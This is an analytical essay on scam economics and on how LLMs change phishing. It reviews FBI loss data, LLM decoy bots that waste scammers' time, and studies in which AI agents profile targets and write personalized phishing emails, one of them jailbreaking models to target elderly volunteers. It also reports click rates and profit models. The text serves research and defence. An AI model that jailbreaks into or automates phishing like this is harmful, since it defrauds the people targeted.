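The scams with the largest reported losses usually depend on conversation. In 2025, victims reported losing $8.6 billion to investment fraud, $2.1 billion to fake technical or customer support, and $929 million to romance and similar confidence scams, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Cryptocurrency investment fraud alone accounted for $7.2 billion across 61,559 complaints, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*. That averages about $117,000 per complaint.

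The main exception is business email compromise, which cost $3 billion. A criminal impersonates an executive or supplier, or takes over their account, to get a payment from a company. One convincing message may be enough. Phishing and spoofing was the category with the most complaints, 191,561 according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), but it isn't among IC3's ten costliest. Its absence from that list understates its importance, because a stolen password can lead to a loss that the FBI records under another category.

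These totals fit the view that scammers make their money through persuasion, but they can't show which stage limits profit. They are even less useful for measuring the effect of AI. The FBI's 2025 report was its first with a section on AI-related scams, and Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints and almost $893 million in losses. That is about 4% of all reported losses, which rose 26% in a year to $20.9 billion. Investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI-related losses and business email compromise just over $30 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI said the figures might be too low. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and those who believed in the relationship may never have suspected it.

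### Decoy victims

Defenders can also use AI to hold conversations cheaply. In 2012 Herley proposed giving scammers more false positives by adding plausible targets who would never pay. Volunteers known as scambaiters already did this by hand, mostly for fun. On his 90% curve, with a gain 20 times the cost, he calculated that a tenfold fall in the density of viable targets from one in 100 would reduce the share of the population that falls victim 45-fold. This overstates the effect of decoys, because they enlarge the population without removing viable people from it. If the decoys looked like ordinary non-viable people, the number of victims would fall about fivefold, and more convincing decoys would hurt scammers more.

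In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) built an LLM system called Chatterbox that poses as a lonely, trusting person on social media. Over seven weeks in 2025, it attracted 4,725 scammer accounts and talked with 568 of them. Excluding the shortest exchanges, conversations lasted nearly eight days on average, and the longest lasted 46 days. The LLM cost about $2 a day, or roughly 20 cents per scammer, though people also had to check its messages.

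The conversations support Herley's premise that scammers care about wasted effort. One scammer complained, in a translated message, that "it costs us money to waste time with him". Most scammers tested whether the decoy was a real person, and a fifth of the conversations included a request for a selfie. Some Nigerian scammers used the slang word "alaye" to find out whether they were talking to another scammer.

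Wasting a scammer's time does much less harm when the scammer's side is automated too. Suppose the scammer in the illustration above pursues every decoy, and each decoy costs the defender 20 cents. If each failure costs the scammer $20, about 21,000 decoys, costing about $4,200 in total, would wipe out the $420,000 profit. If each failure costs two cents, wiping out the $1.98 million profit would take 99 million decoys and cost the defender nearly $20 million.

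A decoy can still hurt an automated scammer by getting the details of an account that receives stolen money. Once a bank closes the account, the scammer has to find another. If losing an account cost the scammer $10,000, slightly more than Krebs's estimate of a mule's value, about 200 successful decoys would offset the same $1.98 million.

Satyam and colleagues modeled this contest with both sides automated. In their simulations, scamming became unprofitable once decoys made up a large enough share of a scammer's contacts. Scammers could respond by screening more carefully before revealing an account, but then they abandoned some real victims. When both sides improved at the same pace, the defender gained more under the model's baseline assumptions.

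Getting the account details is difficult. Only 3.7% of Chatterbox's conversations produced an account on the payment service Cash App, and 2.9% produced a cryptocurrency address, typically after 70 or more messages. A cryptocurrency address is also less useful to obtain than a bank account, because a scammer can replace it for almost nothing. Exposing the address does lasting damage only if an exchange freezes the money or investigators can trace where it went.

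## Heiding's experiments from 2023 to 2026 with personalized emails costing a few cents

An LLM can write the lure as well as conduct the conversation that follows. Between 2023 and 2025, Heiding and co-authors including Schneier ran three experiments measuring how many people clicked on a lure written by an LLM. None of the experiments followed anyone through to a payment, so their implications for profit depend on how much a click is worth.

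### Three experiments

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues ran the first experiment in 2023 for *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*. They recruited 112 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities and sent each an offer of a Starbucks gift card. One group received an ordinary phishing email, which had a click-through rate (the share of recipients who click the link) of 19% to 28%. The rate was 30% to 44% for an email by GPT-4, 69% to 79% for one by human experts, and 43% to 81% for one that combined GPT-4 with the experts' guidelines. The lower figures count every recipient, and the higher ones leave out people who never responded to the study. People usually quote the midpoints, which are 37% for GPT-4, 74% for the experts and 62% for the combination.

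GPT-4 alone did about half as well as the experts, though some of the gap may come from details that are easy to fix. The experts' email had a logo and named the recipient and the university, while GPT-4's didn't name the university. Everyone in a group received the same offer, so the experiment didn't test emails written for one person.

Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024) then predicted in the Harvard Business Review article *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* that full automation would make personalized phishing as cheap as mass email. They also wrote that 60% of participants had fallen for "AI-automated" phishing, but the closest result, 62%, was for emails that experts had helped with. The first study has a similar cost projection, which assumes 15 minutes of labor for a whole campaign and no cost for running the AI. On those assumptions, a million personalized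 emails cost $8.64. At the four cents each that Heiding's team paid in the next experiment, they would cost $40,000.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues published that experiment in February 2026 as *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, but ran it on models from 2024. An AI agent searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an email from it. The profile was accurate and useful for 88% of people and described the wrong person for 4%. Participants had already told the researchers their university and field, which made them easier to find.

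The experiment had 101 participants. In the control group, 12% clicked on a lightly adapted spam email. The rate was 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for the AI-generated emails, and 56% for AI-generated emails that people had checked and edited. When the researchers did the same work as the AI by hand, it took them about 34 minutes per person.

The experiment is good evidence that the AI's emails beat the control email, but weak evidence that they equal an expert's. Each group had only about 25 people, so the AI's true click rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The experts also wrote just a single email, an invitation to join a research project, which went to everyone in their group. It got as many clicks as the AI's emails about each recipient's own work.

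Heiding and colleagues reply that one text was enough because all the recipients were students or researchers, and that it would do badly with a larger, more varied audience. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The experts' result is also hard to interpret because the link accidentally extended over the rest of the message in 11 of their 24 emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. If the error attracted clicks, the email the experts meant to send was less effective than their 54% click rate suggests, but with so few people the difference may be chance.

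In the third experiment, described in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), 12 of 108 older volunteers in California (11%) clicked on an AI-written email. Each volunteer received up to three emails, so the rate per email was 4.5% (12 of 268). A Reuters report in Carrier Management gives a success rate of 5.8% for millions of test emails that customers of the security company Proofpoint sent to their own staff. The emails to the older volunteers did no better, even though the journalists working with Heiding had picked the nine most persuasive from several dozen. The experiment had no control group, and the emails were not based on research into each recipient.

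One of those who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently given his card details to a real scammer. His bank blocked the $200 charge.

### From clicks to profit

To turn clicks into money, Heiding and colleagues used a simple model in which the expected profit from one email is:

click-through rate × q × $136 − cost of the email − wage × time spent

Here q is the conversion rate, the share of clicks that end in money for the attacker, and $136 is an industry estimate of what one successful attack earns. The wage is what the attacker could have earned in an ordinary job. An email costs five cents with AI and one cent without. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of q for phishing, so they used three conversion rates from online marketing: 0.6% (real estate, the lowest of any industry), 2.35% (the median) and 7.9% (food and beverages, the highest).

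Heiding and colleagues concluded that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable. Their preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), gives the same figure. The table compares the two versions' results for an attacker earning a low foreign wage.

| Conversion rate | Expert, preprint | AI, preprint | Ratio | Expert, published | AI, published | Ratio |
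|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$4.60 an hour | $17.90 | none | −$1.40 an hour | $21.10 | none |
| 2.35% | −$2.00 | $94.80 | none | $1.20 | $98.00 | 82 |
| 7.9% | $6.10 | $338.60 | 55 | $9.40 | $341.90 | 36 |

The preprint used a Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, and the published paper used a world average of $2.25. That change alone cuts the ratio at the highest conversion rate from 55 to 36. At the median rate the ratio is 82, but only because the expert earns almost nothing. At the US wage of $34.55, the expert loses money at all three rates, so there is no ratio to report.

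These are also profits per hour of work. At the highest conversion rate, the profit per recipient is about $5.70 for the AI and $4.70 for the expert. Most of the 36-fold gap arises because, in the model, the expert spends 30 minutes on each recipient and the AI spends one minute.

But the expert wrote only one email. If the model counted the half hour once, the expert would earn about $5.80 per recipient, slightly more than the AI. At the foreign wage, half an hour costs $1.13, while each AI email costs about eight cents more than another copy of the expert's. The expert's email is therefore cheaper once the same text can go to about 15 people. The model also counts 15 minutes per recipient for the control email, though it is a copied message, which is why bulk phishing appears to lose money in almost every case.

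Heiding and colleagues also estimated how many people an attacker has to target before an AI system pays for itself. They put the cost of building one at $16,120, for 260 hours of an engineer's time. The attacker recovers this after 2,832 recipients at the highest conversion rate, 9,878 at the median and 45,860 at the lowest. They add that AI earns more than human experts on lists of around 5,000 people. By their own figures, though, the AI earns only about $1 more per recipient than the expert, so it would take a list of about 16,000 people to make up the cost of building it, even with the half hour charged for each recipient.

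### The work after the click

The model leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that this probably overstates the profits. How much it matters depends on the attacker's wage. At the median conversion rate, a click is worth $3.20. After the cost of the AI emails, an attacker on the US wage has about $2 of that left, enough to pay for three and a half minutes of human follow-up per click. Because only one click in 43 leads to a payment, that comes to two and a half hours per paying victim. On the foreign wage, the attacker can afford about 81 minutes per click. Automating the follow-up would make these time limits less restrictive.

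The model also uses the same conversion rate for every email, so a lure that gets four times the clicks brings in about four times the money. Herley argued that this doesn't happen, because many of the people a better lure attracts will never pay. The conversion rate would also fall if the attacker already had more stolen passwords than money mules. By holding the rate fixed, the model assumes that no later stage limits profit, so it can't be used to test whether the lure is the bottleneck.

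Workplace evidence suggests that people who click on a phishing email often go on to do what it asks. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, recorded 6,680 clicks and 4,885 dangerous actions, such as entering a password. That is a rate of about 73%, far above any of the marketing rates, but an attacker still has to turn a stolen password into money. If q were 2.35%, only about one dangerous action in 31 would pay. Most of the failures between click and profit would then happen after the victim had been fooled, as Florêncio and Herley argued.

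Even at five cents, a personalized email is far too expensive for a scam that earns as little per message as pharmacy spam did in 2008. Five cents is about 600 times the retail price of sending one spam message that year.

### How much the lure matters in the field

Larger experiments confirm that the choice of lure greatly affects clicks, even without personalization. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analyzed ten test emails sent to 19,789 employees of a hospital system over eight months. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Training lowered the click-through rate by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. Dameff (2025), a co-author, said in a talk on the experiment, "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!"

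AI can also write effective generic lures. *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-written emails on three organizations. Click-through rates passed 30%, particularly in smaller companies, according to a summary by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026).

The best test so far of whether individual personalization helps is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, in which Czybik and colleagues sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university. Emails that an LLM had personalized from public information got a click-through rate of 10.0% and cost less than three cents each. Two generic emails, one written by a person and one by an LLM, got 4.1% and 3.7%. A phishing researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 people got 24.2%.

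Czybik and colleagues concluded that AI personalization almost triples the click-through rate. But they could send personalized emails only to people with some public information online, while most recipients of the generic emails had none. A fairer comparison uses the roughly 300 recipients of each generic email who did have public information. Their click-through rate was just under 7% for the generic AI email and about 5% for the human-written one. Personalization raises the rate by about half compared with the generic AI email, or doubles it compared with the human-written one. For the third of people with the most information online, personalization made almost no difference.

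Measured against the generic AI email, which is the fairer comparison, spending three cents on personalization raises the click rate by three or four percentage points. That is worthwhile if a click brings in more than about 80 cents to a dollar after the cost of follow-up. A click is worth several times that at Heiding's median conversion rate, but 82 cents at his lowest, where personalization roughly breaks even.

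The experiment probably underestimates what AI can do. Czybik and colleagues used small models on their own hardware, and the university had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming. The models in Heiding's second experiment were stronger, but still far behind the best models of 2026. A better model might match the researcher's 24.2% without the seven minutes of human work.

Criminals were slower to adopt AI than a 50-fold gain in profit would suggest. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026) reports data from Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training. AI-generated emails made up less than 5% of the attacks Hoxhunt observed for most of 2025, then increased 14-fold late in the year. Some AI-written emails may have gone unrecognized before then. The increase shows that attackers find AI useful for writing. However, the data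 don't separate generic AI-written emails from personalized ones or show whether either made more money.

Other widely quoted figures add no new evidence. In 2025 Microsoft gave click-through rates of 54% for AI-automated phishing and 12% for standard phishing. These match Heiding's AI and control groups exactly, so Microsoft was probably repeating his result. VPN Central's *2026 Spam and Phishing Report Reveals AI Surge* quotes the company Hunto AI as giving 12% for "human-written phishing messages", but in Heiding's experiment the email human experts wrote also got 54%.

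### Filtering with the same models

LLMs can also read incoming mail and flag suspicious messages. Heiding and colleagues estimated that this would cost $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails with models available in 2025. In their test, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and flagged no legitimate ones. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails from the experiment.

Claude's result is less reliable than it looks. It caught all of the roughly 300 phishing emails from the researchers' own AI tool, but only 81% of the 53 ordinary phishing emails. The test included only 18 legitimate emails, so a filter that wrongly flags 15% of genuine messages could still have classified all 18 correctly. Heiding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of all email is phishing. At that rate, a filter that wrongly blocked 1% of genuine mail would stop about as many genuine messages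 as scams.

If a filter did work that well in practice, it would hurt personalized phishing more than the low price of each email suggests. An attacker facing 97.25% detection would have to send about 36 emails, at a total cost of $1.82, for each one that arrived. With Heiding's 54% click-through rate and median conversion rate, an email that arrives earns $1.72, so the attacker would lose money even before doing any follow-up.
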